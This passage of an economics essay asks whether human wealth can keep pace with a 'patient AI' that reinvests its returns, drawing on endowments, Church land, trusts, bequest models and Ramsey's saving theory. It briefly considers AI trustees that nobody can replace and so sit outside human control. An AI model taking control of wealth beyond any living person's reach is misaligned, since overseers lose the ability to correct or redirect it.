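Suppose two universities each have $100 million and earn 5% a year after inflation. One spends the whole return and still has $100 million after 50 years. The other reinvests everything and has about $1.15 billion, which makes the first university's fund about 9% the size of the second's. The university that spends its return falls behind a patient AI just as the permanent foundation in the previous section did.

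Tobin's rule may not even preserve the university's activities. American incomes per head grew by around 2% a year over the decades Hansmann studied. If professors' salaries rise at that rate, a constant fund that pays for 50 professors now will pay for about 19 in 50 years. To keep the number steady, the trustees would have to spend 3% and reinvest 2%, which would pay for only 30 professors from the start. Some writers on university finance want endowments to grow for this reason. Hansmann objects that it makes little sense to buy less education now in order to buy more later, when it will be more expensive.

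Gifts replace some of the money that universities withdraw from their endowments. In the 2025 fiscal year, the institutions in NACUBO and Commonfund's survey withdrew $33.4 billion and received $14.0 billion in new gifts, so their net withdrawal was about 2% of their assets. But gifts from people move wealth to universities without adding to humanity's total.

Yale's records suggest how much spending can reduce an endowment's growth over a long period. Measured in 1967 dollars, Yale's endowment grew from $253.5 million in 1939 to $409.2 million in 1985, even with new gifts every year. By a rough calculation, if Yale had earned its estimated 4.5% a year and reinvested everything, the 1939 fund would have reached about $1.9 billion without any gifts.

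### Why universities hold endowments

Hansmann asked why universities save at all. Large companies usually borrow some of their capital, and so do most private universities in Japan. But Yale owned its buildings, land and collections outright, and had an endowment he guessed was worth about as much as all of these combined.

The usual explanation was fairness to future students, but Hansmann thought this was weak because they will probably be richer than today's students. A university that cared about equality between generations might borrow now and let later students repay the debt through higher fees.

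Endowments could also protect universities in bad times. In 1986, Yale's was large enough to replace all its federal funding for 20 years. But when costs rose and income stalled in the 1970s, Yale withdrew only about 2.2% of its endowment a year, after subtracting new gifts. The decade is an imperfect test of whether endowments offer this protection, because Yale would have had to sell shares after their prices had fallen.

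Universities also built endowments to become independent of politicians. Between 1700 and 1800, Harvard received 55% of its income from the Massachusetts legislature, which sometimes cut the money when Harvard resisted its views. By the 1840s, Harvard and Yale each got more than 40% of their income from endowments. This freed them from the legislatures, but Harvard came under the influence of the Boston businessmen who had given the money.

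People can also use an endowment to pass on their values. Those who fear their successors will care too little about free inquiry, or about a particular religion, can pay in advance for an institution that teaches it. Passing on values could be an expansive end if the institution has to compete with others for influence. Hansmann suggested that spending the money on teachers, buildings and research might work better than keeping it in shares, since that spending also affects later generations.

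He also considered a less flattering explanation. Trustees often come from business and find it easier to judge a fund than a philosophy department, so they may treat a growing endowment as a goal in itself. Universities also sometimes seem to compete for the largest endowment, and one that wants to be the richest may never feel it has enough. This motive resembles that of Carroll's owner, who enjoys wealth without using it up. Yet most universities thought to have this motive follow rules that spend roughly the whole real return.

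### Higher returns for larger funds

Some universities can spend a lot from their endowments and still see them grow, because they earn unusually high returns. Piketty (2014), in *University Endowments, Education and Social Mobility*, found that American endowments earned an average of 8.2% a year between 1980 and 2010, after inflation and management costs, and that larger ones earned more. The table's last two columns are illustrative calculations that assume each fund spends 5% of its value a year and receives no gifts.

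| Endowment | Real return, 1980–2010 | Growth after spending 5% | Size after 50 years, compared with an equal fund that earns 8.2% and spends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 6.2% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Over $1 billion | 8.8% | 3.8% | 13% |
| Harvard, Yale and Princeton | 10.2% | 5.2% | 25% |

Even Harvard, Yale and Princeton would fall behind a patient AI that earned the average return. But they would slightly outgrow one that earned only 5%, while still spending 5% a year on students and research.

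Piketty attributes the difference to economies of scale. Harvard spent nearly $100 million a year managing its investments, only about 0.3% of its endowment. A university with a $1 billion endowment would have had to spend a tenth of it each year to hire the same people. Large endowments also put more than 60% of their money into assets such as private companies and hedge funds, compared with about 10% for the smallest.

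Large funds' advantage in returns may be smaller than it looks. *Do The Rich Know Better?* reproduces Piketty's result but finds that the link between size and return becomes negligible or even negative after adjusting for risk. The large funds may have earned more only because they took more risk. Piketty had argued against this explanation because their returns varied only slightly more than those of smaller funds.

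Recent results are mixed too. Institutional Investor's *Performance of Small and Large Endowments Once Again Diverge* reports that endowments under $50 million earned 13% in the 2024 fiscal year, while those over $5 billion earned 9.1%. Over ten years, the largest earned 8.3% a year, against 6.8% for all the institutions surveyed. In 2025, size made little difference, according to Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Review of Endowments*. Unlike Piketty's figures, these aren't adjusted for inflation, so they look too high by comparison.

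If size does raise returns, AI owners can benefit too. *Global Inequality of Wealth in the Twenty-First Century*, Toche's lecture slides on Piketty's book, gives average wealth as about €60,000 for each of the world's 4.5 billion adults. One percent of their total wealth, AI's starting share in the first section's example, would be about €2.7 trillion, or roughly a hundred times Harvard's endowment at the time. An AI that managed it as a single fund could afford any investment adviser.

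Trammell and Patel expect large private investors to keep some advantage after full automation, because the fastest-growing companies may be open only to them. AI could narrow the gap with small savers by pooling their money or making private companies easier to value, but Trammell and Patel doubt the gap would close entirely.

### Church land and the dead hand

The medieval Church could gain a share of wealth without reinvesting its income. A family's heirs might divide its land or sell it to pay their debts, but a religious corporation had no heirs and kept what donors gave it. Suppose that each year donors gave the Church 0.2% of the land it did not yet own. If it started with no land and never sold any, it would own about 26% after 150 years, even if it spent all the rent.

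The Church once held shares of this size. According to Piketty, it owned 25–30% of all property in Spain around 1750 and nearly 25% in France around 1780, counting the value of its right to collect tithes. In 2010, all non-profit organisations together, including churches, universities and foundations, held 6% in the United States, 3% in Japan and less than 1% in France.

A rule against selling preserved the Church's share of wealth better than Tobin's rule would preserve a university's today, because land was the main form of wealth and its supply barely grew. Whoever owned a tenth of the fields and never sold them still owned a tenth a century later. A university that keeps the value of its stocks constant owns a shrinking share of wealth as companies build new factories. An institution that wanted to keep its share after full automation might therefore do better to hold land, if land stayed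 important. Trammell and Patel suggest that land could become much more valuable if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Kings disliked perpetual owners because such owners cost them money. In England, the Crown collected dues when land passed to an heir, but a corporation never died, so it never owed them. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, from the Latin for "dead hand". Edward I's statutes of 1279 and 1290 tried to stop more land from passing to the Church.

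The laws evidently left the Church with a great deal, because the English state seized the monasteries' wealth in the sixteenth century. Hansmann compares this with China, where the Tang dynasty took the wealth of Buddhist monasteries in 845. He writes that both seizures happened partly because people felt the monasteries owned too much for the services they provided. The Chinese monasteries had also turned much of the country's valuable metal into religious images, so nobody could use it for anything else. France's revolutionaries confiscated Church property too, and Spanish governments forced the Church to sell much of its land during the nineteenth century, as *Prologue to Property Societies* (2019) describes.

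Confiscation was close to a total loss for a monastery's founders, but for humanity as a whole it only transferred wealth from some people to others. It might even have raised output by putting idle metal back to use.

A patient AI would resemble a medieval abbey, because it need not die or divide its property among heirs. States that acted against the "dead hand", the permanent ownership of property by institutions such as abbeys, might act against AI owners for similar reasons. For now, the newest restrictions fall on human institutions. Congress has raised taxes on university investments (CIO, *In 'Turbulent Year,' University Endowments Report Average 10.9% Return*). Piketty wants a special tax scale for non-profit endowments, to stop a few organisations from gaining too much power (Capital Research Center, *Thomas Piketty Proposes Specific Tax Scale for Nonprofit Endowments*).

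### How an institution's purpose changes

An institution can keep its money but drift from its founders' aims. Christiano argues that a foundation can expand its influence only by hiring people, and that new staff slowly pull its aims back towards those of the people it can hire. Suppose the original staff share all the founders' aims, recruits share 60% of them, and 5% of the staff leave and are replaced each year. Average agreement with the founders falls to about 80% after 14 years and 63% after 50. It then settles near 60%, unless the values of potential recruits also change, as they surely would over several centuries.

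Donors can change an institution's purpose too. Tait describes how the investor Marc Rowan campaigned successfully to remove the University of Pennsylvania's president in 2023, and sent its trustees a four-page document demanding changes to its culture and governance. She thinks a small number of very rich donors now threaten universities' independence. She also thinks universities should spend more from their endowments to protect themselves from a hostile government, a use Hansmann found little sign of in the 1970s.

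The people who run an institution also come to pursue goals that its founders did not set. According to Hansmann, very few founders of large American foundations forbade them to spend their capital, yet most of the foundations avoid doing so. Staff may prefer a large reserve because it makes their jobs safer. He doubts that this fully explains university endowments, because professors can expect to stay only about 20 years on average and many would rather spend more on current work.

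This kind of value drift could slow the decline in humanity's share of wealth by making institutions save more than their founders asked. Christiano observes that organisations that value expansion for its own sake find it easier to expand than those that want it only as a means. A charity that grows so that it can later cure a disease has to keep resisting the temptation to start curing people now, while one that values growth itself does not. Over time, more of the wealth that institutions hold could end up with those that have lost their original purpose. Christiano hopes this is a temporary weakness, since an organisation that could reason reliably from distant goals to present actions would expand just as readily whatever its goals were.

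Whether a changed institution still counts as retained wealth depends on whose wealth is being measured. Harvard was Unitarian in the early nineteenth century. A donor who gave to it then to spread Unitarianism might regard most of today's $53 billion endowment as lost, while one who wanted a great university would be delighted. In measuring humanity's share of wealth, all of it counts for as long as people control it.

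### AI staff and AI trustees

A founder who could staff an institution with AI systems would not depend on whoever applied for the jobs. If one system shared the founder's aims, the institution could grow by copying it. Trammell and Patel mention that AI might give ancestors fuller control over the wealth they leave behind. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter over a century. Each institution starts with 100 and earns 5% a year.

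| Institution | Wealth after 100 years | Part that serves the founders' aims | Part under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends its whole return and keeps its purpose | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinvests everything under human trustees, who divert 1% of what still serves the founders to other aims each year | 13,150 | 4,810 | 13,150 |
| Reinvests everything under AI trustees that never change their aims and that nobody can replace | 13,150 | 13,150 | 0 |

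The human trustees' drift reduces the wealth serving the founders' aims as much as spending an extra 1% a year on something the founders didn't care about would. The drifting fund still ends up with 48 times as much wealth serving those aims as the institution that spends its return. But that institution has also been funding exactly the purposes the founders chose all along, so at a 5% discount rate its plan is worth 100 today, compared with about 37 for the drifting fund.

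AI staff, like a patient AI, would avoid drifting from an institution's purpose only if their aims stayed fixed. Copies of one system also share its mistakes. Human staff change slowly, and those who remember the original purpose can object, but a single update could change every AI employee at once. The company that supplied the updates would then have more influence over the institution than any donor.

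Perfect loyalty to a founder's instructions could also cause problems. Hansmann explains that English and American law generally refuses to enforce permanent restrictions on property, because a purpose that seemed sensible to the owner can become useless after the owner dies. Charities are an exception, though a court can redirect their money when the original purpose has clearly become impracticable. An AI trustee that followed its instructions exactly might keep funding the search for a cure for a disease that no longer existed. The founder could tell it to work out what he or she would have wanted in new circumstances, but that would let it reinterpret its purpose, which would bring back the risk of drift.

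AI employees working for human trustees need not reduce the human share of wealth, because the trustees could still dismiss them. AI trustees are harder to classify. If they serve a founder who died a century ago, they aren't pursuing their own ends, but no living person controls the money either. The human share should probably include such a fund only while living people can replace its trustees or change its purpose. Founders who feared that their fund would drift from its original purpose would want to remove that power, and any fund they protected this way would no longer be under human control.

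## Providing for descendants

Many people leave something to their children. A bequest, like any other gift between people, doesn't change humanity's total wealth until somebody spends it. Whether family fortunes can keep up with a patient AI therefore depends on how much each generation spends before passing on the rest. Economists have two main models of how parents make that choice.

### Two reasons to leave a bequest

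In the dynastic model, parents value their children's welfare, and the children value their own children's, so the parents indirectly care about every later generation. In *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974), the economist Robert Barro applied this idea to public debt. If a government cuts taxes now and taxes the next generation to repay the debt, dynastic parents save the tax cut and bequeath it so their children can pay those taxes. The family behaves like one very long-lived person, as long as gifts in one direction or the other link every generation to the next.

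In the "warm glow" model, parents enjoy the act of giving. They care about the size of the bequest, not what it does for the children.

Simple versions of the two models can produce exactly the same bequest. Suppose a parent consumes C, leaves B, and gets satisfaction from each according to its logarithm. A warm-glow parent maximises

ln C + b ln B

where b measures how much they enjoy giving. The best choice is to leave a fraction b/(1 + b) of their resources.

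A dynastic parent gives their child's lifetime welfare a weight β, the child does the same for the grandchild, and so on. Leaving 1% more lets every later generation consume 1% more, and with logarithmic utility an extra 1% is worth the same to each of them. To the parent, these gains have a total weight of β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1 − β). The dynastic parent therefore acts like a warm-glow parent whose b is β/(1 − β), and leaves a fraction β of their wealth.

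If β is 0.55, b is about 1.2, and a parent of either type with $1 million consumes $450,000 and leaves $550,000. The dynastic parent treats the bequest as deferred consumption, valuing it for what descendants will do with it. The warm-glow parent has already had the satisfaction of leaving it, even though the $550,000 is still unspent in both cases.

The two kinds of parents would respond differently if their children's prospects changed. Suppose a government taxed AI companies to pay every young person a generous income. Dynastic parents would leave less, because their children would need it less, while warm-glow parents would leave as much as before.

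Neither parent in the example saves enough to keep up with a patient AI. Consuming 45% of a fortune over a 30-year generation is equivalent to consuming about 2% a year, the rate in the first section's example. If every family did this, the human share of wealth would fall from 99% to 50% in fewer than eight generations, or about 230 years. For that to take 1,000 years, each generation would have to leave about 87% of its fortune to the next.

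Real parents probably care less about their heirs than the dynastic model assumes. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that people value money left to heirs less than money for their own future consumption, and that around half of what they leave is money they would have needed if they had lived longer.

In *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes argue that the same dollar often serves as both a precaution and a bequest. They compare wealth to traveller's cheques, which people take on holiday just in case and mostly bring home. In their model, young households facing uncertain earnings, medical bills and lifespans save 14.0% of their income. Adding a strong wish to leave a bequest raises this only to 15.2%. They call the wish altruistic, but in their formula the parent values the bequest itself, as in the warm-glow model.

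Their survey evidence fits this. Nearly half of American households in 1998 thought leaving an inheritance was important, but only 8% named their children or their estate as a reason for saving. If AI made medical care cheap and good insurance easy to buy, many people would lose their main reason for holding wealth in old age and might spend it. Dynan and colleagues make an exception for the very wealthy, who own a large part of the capital and whose saving might depend much more on the wish to leave a bequest.

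### Children as consumption and investment

Parents also provide for descendants by having and raising children. In 1960, the economist Gary Becker analysed children as durable goods. Parents pay to raise a child and enjoy the child's company for decades, much as they might buy a house and enjoy living in it, so the child is partly consumption. A child who works on the family farm or supports elderly parents is also an investment. Becker expected richer parents to want slightly more children but spend much more on each.

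Becker and Barro (1988), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, combined this with the dynastic model, so that parents choose how many children to have as well as how much to consume. In their model, higher interest rates lead families to have more children but don't make consumption per person grow faster from one generation to the next. If returns rose several-fold after full automation, the model would point towards larger families. This prediction is doubtful, because people in richer countries tend to have fewer children, which models of this kind have trouble explaining.

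Automation would also change what a child adds to humanity's wealth. Suppose a person consumes $800,000 over a lifetime, including the cost of their upbringing, and produces $900,000, both in present value. The retained share, θ, of what that person consumes is about 1.1, so an additional person makes humanity slightly richer. If machines do all the paid work and the person produces nothing, θ is zero, and an additional person reduces humanity's wealth by the full $800,000, though parents may want the child just as much.

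The number of children people have may also affect how patient humanity becomes. Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, try to explain why real interest rates have fallen from around 11–12% in the fourteenth century to 2–3% today. They treat children as "a form of saving", because parents give up consumption now for the sake of their descendants. Patient people save more, so in this model they have more children. If the children inherit some of that patience, each generation is a little more patient than the last, and interest rates fall because people need less reward for waiting.

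Some evidence supports each step. Studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families found that parents pass on their preferences to their children. Stefanski and Trew found in German survey data that people who described themselves as more patient had more children, after allowing for age and income. They calculate that selection for patience can explain most of the fall in interest rates over seven centuries. They acknowledge that the link between patience and family size is the least studied part of the argument.

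If they are right, humans are slowly becoming more like patient AI, but probably too slowly to matter. Suppose a tenth of the population is patient and grows by 10% each generation, while the rest stays the same size and every child is exactly as patient as its parents. The patient group would make up half the population after about 23 generations, or nearly 700 years. After 230 years, when AI reaches half of all wealth in the first section's example, they would make up only 19% of the population, though they would own a larger share of human wealth because they save more.

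Selection might also stop before people become very patient. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculates that if human preferences have reached an evolutionary equilibrium, the long-term real interest rate should be about 2% a year. At that rate, people value something a generation away half as much as the same thing now, which matches the half of a parent's genes that a child inherits. People who discounted the future at 2% and had the logarithmic tastes described above would consume about 2% of their wealth a year. Stefanski and Trew's model has no such stopping point, because the most patient family line eventually dominates.

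### More heirs and more consumers

If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year and its membership by 2%, wealth per head grows by about 3%. After a century the family is about 130 times richer, but it has seven times as many members, so each member has about 18 times as much as each founder did.

A widow with $10 million can leave it all to one child or $2 million to each of five, and humanity at first owns the same amount either way. But if each child spends $100,000 a year, one heir uses up 1% of the fortune annually, while five use up 5%.

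Population growth can therefore make human spending grow as fast as human wealth, even if nobody wants a higher standard of living. In the table, each person's spending is fixed, everyone earns 5% a year, and humans start with 99% of all wealth and at first spend 2% of theirs a year.

| Growth in the number of people | Human share of wealth in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| 1% a year | 98.0% |
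| 2% a year | 97.1% |
| 2.5% a year | 95.2% |
| 3% a year | Falls towards zero, passing half after 230 years |

If the population grows at 3% a year, spending and wealth grow at the same rate, so people spend 2% of their wealth every year forever. If the population grew any faster, they would eventually run out of wealth.

A population growing by 3% a year would multiply a thousandfold in 230 years, which is hard to imagine on Earth. But total spending would also grow by about 3% a year if the population grew by 1% and spending per person grew by 2%, and neither rate looks unusual by the standards of the past century. People who filled new planets with descendants could reach 3% through population growth alone.

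Some writers expect the groups with the highest birthrates to inherit the earth. Trammell and Patel think this would stop being true after full automation, because nearly all income would then come from capital, which large families would have to divide among more children. But if governments permanently limited inequality, children from large families would no longer be relatively poor, and people with many children would gain a larger share of wealth.

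The age at which children inherit would matter more too. Young people can now build up wealth before their parents die by saving part of their wages. Without wages, they would depend on what their parents gave them. Trammell and Patel point out that if people lived much longer and still passed on their wealth only at death, an heir could be orders of magnitude richer in their last two or three decades than for most of their life.

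### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson tried to stop his family from spending his fortune for as long as the law allowed. He came to England from a Swiss banking family in 1760 with £12,000 and became one of the country's richest merchant bankers. He died in 1797 and left about £800,000. The Scottish Law Commission, which reviewed the case while considering trust law reform, reports that his wife and children received comfortable but limited sums. About £600,000 went into a trust.

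The trustees had to spend all the trust's income on more land until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive when Thellusson died was dead. There were nine, counting unborn twins. The fund would then go in equal parts to the eldest male descendant of each of his three sons, so nobody alive in 1797 could receive any of it.

Forecasts of the fund's growth alarmed people. According to the court report, the fund would exceed £19 million if it lasted 70 years and earned 5%. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) mentions an estimate of up to £38.4 million. The family sued within nine months. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will "so unkind and so illiberal", but ruled it legal in 1799.

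He then introduced a bill to stop anyone else from doing the same. One supporter warned that so much property in one person's hands could endanger the state, and the bill passed by 50 votes to 3. The Accumulations Act 1800 let people order a trust to accumulate income only for a limited time, such as their own lifetime, the 21 years after their death, or the childhood of certain heirs. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's will, which the House of Lords upheld in 1805.

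The last of the nine men died in 1856. At 5%, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million by then. According to a historian whom the Commission quotes, the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds in 1859.

That historian blamed the family and its lawyers. The lawsuits lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. But if the trust had paid all £150,000 on the first day, the rest would still have grown to £8 million at 5%, so legal bills can explain only part of the shortfall.

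The estate also earned much less than 5%. In 1831 another Lord Chancellor, Lord Brougham, said it had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, a return of about 3.3%. Reinvesting at that rate would still have produced about £4 million. But by 1831 the income had risen only to about £22,000. Unless rents had fallen a lot, the trustees must have added very little capital in more than 30 years.

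The failure cost humanity less than it cost the heirs, since much of the missing money presumably went to lawyers, agents and officials, who could save or spend it as they liked. The founder had also wanted a peerage for the Thellussons, and his eldest son became a peer in 1806 without the fund's help.

Sitkoff argues that people were wrong to fear such trusts, because a trust can concentrate wealth only if it earns more than all other investments, which is nearly impossible. His argument overlooks the other owners' spending. By the first section's formula, a trust that earns the same return as everyone else and pays out nothing will outgrow any owner who consumes. Thellusson's trust failed because it did not reinvest its income, but a trust with cheap, honest, automated management might reinvest successfully.

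### Trusts that never end

Thellusson had to measure the length of his trust by the lives of living people because of the rule against perpetuities, which English courts developed in the late seventeenth century. The rule requires any future claim to property to become definite within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. It lets people provide for the family they know and for the next generation's childhood, but not for strangers in the distant future.

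More than half of American states have now abolished the rule against perpetuities (Kades, 2024, *Of Piketty and Perpetuities*). England kept a limit, but the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* relaxed it, allowing new trusts to last 125 years. The Act also freed most new trusts from the limits on accumulating income that Parliament had imposed because of the Thellusson case.

Sitkoff traces the American change to a federal tax reform in 1986. It let people put up to a set amount, $1.5 million at death by 2005, into a trust that could support successive generations without further estate tax. The exemption lasted as long as state law let the trust last, so states competed for trust business by letting trusts last forever. By 2003, about $100 billion had moved to the states that had done so.

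Such trusts, often called dynasty trusts, could save a family a great deal of tax. In 2005 the top rate of estate tax was 47%. Losing 47% of its fortune every 30 years would slow the growth of a family's wealth as much as consuming an extra 2.1% of it each year. For humanity as a whole, the tax is only a transfer, and any loss depends on what the government does with the money.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, concluded that people wanted perpetual trusts to avoid tax rather than to control their descendants. This is a reason to doubt that today's dynasty trusts will accumulate for centuries, since a founder who only wants to avoid tax has no need to stop a great-grandchild from spending. Sitkoff notes that most of these trusts allow the trustee to accumulate income but don't require it, so heirs can press for payments. He thinks it is hard enough for such a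 trust to keep pace with inflation.

Some American fortunes have nevertheless grown quickly. According to The New Republic's *In Praise of the Idle Rich Wastrel*, 27 families appeared on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in both 1983 and 2020, and their wealth grew by more than 1,000% in between. That is about 6.7% a year after their spending. But the figure excludes families that fell off the list because their heirs spent or lost the money.

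Losing an inheritance would have more lasting consequences after full automation. Suppose a brother and sister inherit $10 million each and she spends all but $100,000. Today she could take a job and save part of her wages. If labour earned almost nothing, she could only invest what she had left, at the same return as her brother or a lower one. In every later generation, her descendants would have at most a hundredth as much wealth as his, unless they consumed a smaller fraction of their wealth than his did. Trammell and Patel think recovery from such a "splurge" would be essentially impossible.

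They expect families who foresee this to invest more in "commitment technology", meaning ways to bind themselves and their heirs to a plan. Family trusts that pay an income but protect the capital already do this, and AI trustees could be the next form. An older form was the fee tail, which kept land in a family by preventing each heir from selling it. Most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago.

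Even if heirs can't spend a trust's money, the family's share of wealth can shrink because the trustees invest too cautiously. Trammell and Patel argue that, among people who save equally, nearly all wealth will eventually belong to those who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which is to choose the mix of risky and safe investments that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Wealth grows more slowly with less risk than this, and taking much more risk eventually leads to losing nearly everything. Sitkoff notes that the law long pushed trustees towards mortgages and bonds, so many family trusts probably took too little risk to keep their share.

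Living heirs also need an income. In the 1740s a Scottish landowner, John M'Culloch, arranged that for 60 years after he and his wife had died, most of the income from his estates would be used to buy more land for later generations. His heirs complained that they were too poor to pay for an education, and in 1752 the court struck the scheme down. The judge who reported the case objected that M'Culloch's descendants might one day have a great estate "and the heirs in the mean time starve". A trust like this would be much crueller to heirs who had no wages. A very large fortune could support them on a tiny fraction of its returns, but a small one could not support them and also grow as fast as a patient AI's.

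### Heirs who want different things

A commitment can keep a fortune in the family without preserving the founder's goals. A man may save so that his descendants can explore space, but his grandchildren may prefer to breed horses. His money would then serve different values, even if the trust had lost none of it.

How much it matters that descendants' aims drift from the founder's depends on why the founder saved. In the dynastic model, parents want their children to be well off by the children's own standards, so they aren't disappointed if a descendant's interests differ from theirs. Warm-glow parents get their satisfaction from giving the money, so later drift doesn't reduce it. Founders who want their descendants to carry out a particular project do lose from drift, and have reason to save less if they expect it. If each generation keeps only 80% of the previous one's aims, about a third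 of the money will serve the founder's aims after five generations.

Christiano considers this problem as a possible objection to his strategy-stealing assumption, since humans who keep their wealth but not their values might seem to have lost their influence anyway. He replies that each generation inherited its freedom from people with different values and should pass it on. On this view, parents should want what they leave the next generation to include the freedom to choose differently.

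This is a good answer to a parent who objects to horses, but it works less well if the heirs use their freedom to give up the inheritance. In a comment on the same post, Christiano says he is particularly concerned that people might hand what they own to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Heirs who did that, or who spent everything, would leave the next generation nothing to choose with.

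Law reformers have looked for a compromise between binding heirs completely and not binding them at all. The Scottish Law Commission proposed removing fixed limits on how long a private trust's instructions could last, but letting a court change the instructions after 25 years if circumstances had changed. The court would consider the founder's wishes but not be bound by them. Families who wanted to pass their freedom on to their heirs could also write narrower trusts, which protected most of the capital and barred heirs from handing control of it to an AI, but let each generation decide how to use the income.

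People who want to provide for their descendants would have to decide how much capital to protect. As with a university's endowment, keeping each heir's purchasing power constant would take much less saving than keeping the family's share of the world's wealth. To keep that share, they could spend at most a slightly larger fraction of their wealth than a patient AI does.

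## What happens when only some people have such goals

Few families would save enough to keep their share of the world's wealth beside a patient AI, but humanity could still keep most of its share if a minority of them did. In the first section's example, everyone used up 2% of their wealth a year. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that AI systems own 1% of all wealth, humans who reinvest everything own 10%, and other humans own the remaining 89% and use up 2% of it a year. Everyone earns the same return.

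| Years from the start | Human share if everyone uses up 2% | Human share if some reinvest everything | Reinvestors' part of human wealth | Other humans' share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 10% | 89% |
| 100 | 93% | 96% | 45% | 52% |
| 200 | 64% | 92% | 86% | 13% |
| 230 | 50% | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 300 | 20% | 91% | 98% | 2% |
| 400 | 3% | 91% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

After 230 years, humans own about 92% of all wealth instead of 50%. Their share settles just below 91%, because the reinvestors start with ten times as much wealth as AI and the wealth of both grows at the same rate.

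In the example, AI never owns half of everything, because human wealth shifts towards people who spend nothing. Humans as a whole start by using up 1.8% of their wealth a year, but this average falls to 1.1% after a century and below 0.2% after 230 years. If every person instead kept spending at the starting rate, AI would own half of everything after about 256 years.

The final human share depends only on how the reinvestors' starting wealth compares with AI's. If AI started with 1% of total wealth, the human share would settle at 50% if the reinvestors also started with 1%, and at 9% if they started with 0.1%. If everyone else were persuaded to use up 1% of their wealth a year instead of 2%, the human share would change more slowly but settle at the same level.

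The reinvestors reduce other people's share of wealth. After 230 years, the other humans own less than 8% of all wealth, because the reinvestors outgrow them just as AI does. If the reinvestors had spent like everyone else, the other humans would still own about 45%. As in the first section, the other humans could still become much richer while their share fell.

Small yearly losses from the reinvestors' own wealth would also matter. Settlers or patient donors whose projects cost them 1% of their wealth a year, compared with ordinary investment, would lose their tenfold lead over AI in about 230 years.

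### The thrifty and the improvident

The theory behind this example comes from Ramsey (1928). In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, he imagined families who live forever and discount the future at different rates. A family with a discount rate of 3% gives a benefit next year about 3% less weight than the same benefit now. It saves while the interest rate is above 3% and runs down its wealth when the rate is below. As families build up capital, the interest rate falls, until nobody wants to save any more. By then society has split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

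Ramsey used "bliss" to mean the greatest enjoyment that economic resources can provide. He assumed that a finite income could buy it, so a thrifty family stops saving once it reaches bliss. His upper class contains every family whose discount rate is below the final interest rate, and even the most patient of them owns no more than it needs for bliss. People with expansive ends have no such stopping point. If a few families in his model never reached bliss, they would keep saving after the rest had stopped and push the interest rate down further. As the rate fell below more families' discount rates, those families would run down their capital, until only the most patient owned any.

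In Ramsey's model, the improvident borrow until they can only just pay the interest and stay alive. The spenders in the example above do much better. For someone with the logarithmic tastes described in the previous section, spending 2% of wealth a year implies a discount rate of 2%, well below the 5% return. By Ramsey's standard they are thrifty. They would slide towards subsistence only if the return fell below 2%, and full automation might keep it from falling that far.

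Ramsey acknowledged that his main argument assumes a community's motives never change, so that no later generation selfishly consumes what earlier ones saved. He thought the most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy people's savings. He also thought an economy might take centuries to settle down.

In another version, he assumed that people don't care about their heirs. Everyone starts working life with no capital and spends their savings on an annuity before dying. Patient people still save more when young, but they pass nothing on, so no class of families accumulates the capital. The result therefore requires either very long-lived owners or heirs who keep saving. An AI system might be a long-lived owner, while a human family would need the trusts and commitments that Trammell and Patel expect.

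### Patience and good judgement

Investors also gain or lose share by predicting well or badly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, studied a market in which people bet on uncertain events. In their simplest example, each investor consumes a fixed fraction of their wealth each period and divides the rest among bets according to how likely they think each outcome is. Whether an investor lasts depends on a number that Blume and Easley call the survival index:

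survival index = ln β − I

With these tastes, β is the fraction of wealth the investor keeps for the future. The term I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's true probability and q is the probability the investor gives it. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero.

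To see how patience trades off against accuracy, suppose investors bet once a year on an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Someone who spends 2% of their wealth a year and judges the odds correctly has an index of about −0.020. Someone who spends nothing but thinks the chance is 60% has almost the same index. A patient AI that made this mistake every year would therefore gain no share from a human who spent 2% and judged the odds correctly. If AI predicts better than people do, the comparison favours AI, and human reinvestors would need advice as good as the AI's own.

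In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), the same two economists extended the idea to any Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. They argued that discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives. In *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Massari (2013) found a counterexample to one of their theorems, which gave a sufficient condition for an investor's share to vanish. The result for the simpler market described above, where nobody learns, has a separate proof.

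That proof has two conditions that an automated economy might not meet. The first is that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley mention an example with incomplete markets in which an overly optimistic investor saves too much and comes to dominate. People who overestimate their investment returns could gain a larger share of wealth in the same way.

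The other condition is that total resources stay within a fixed limit. The result can still hold if resources grow slowly, but it may fail if they grow quickly, as Trammell and Patel expect them to after full automation. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models a growing economy in which investors' survival depends on a single index that combines the accuracy of their beliefs, their patience and their aversion to risk.

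In models like these, one number, γ (gamma), usually measures both how much people dislike risk and how quickly extra consumption loses its value for them. With a γ of 2, for example, doubling consumption cuts the value of another unit to a quarter. At a constant return r, someone with a discount rate of δ (delta) chooses to let their wealth grow by (r − δ)/γ a year and consumes the rest of the return. If the return is 5%, a perfectly patient person (δ = 0) with a γ of 2 lets their wealth grow by 2.5% a year and consumes the other 2.5%. Someone with a discount rate of 1% and a γ of 1 consumes only 1%, so their wealth grows by 4%.

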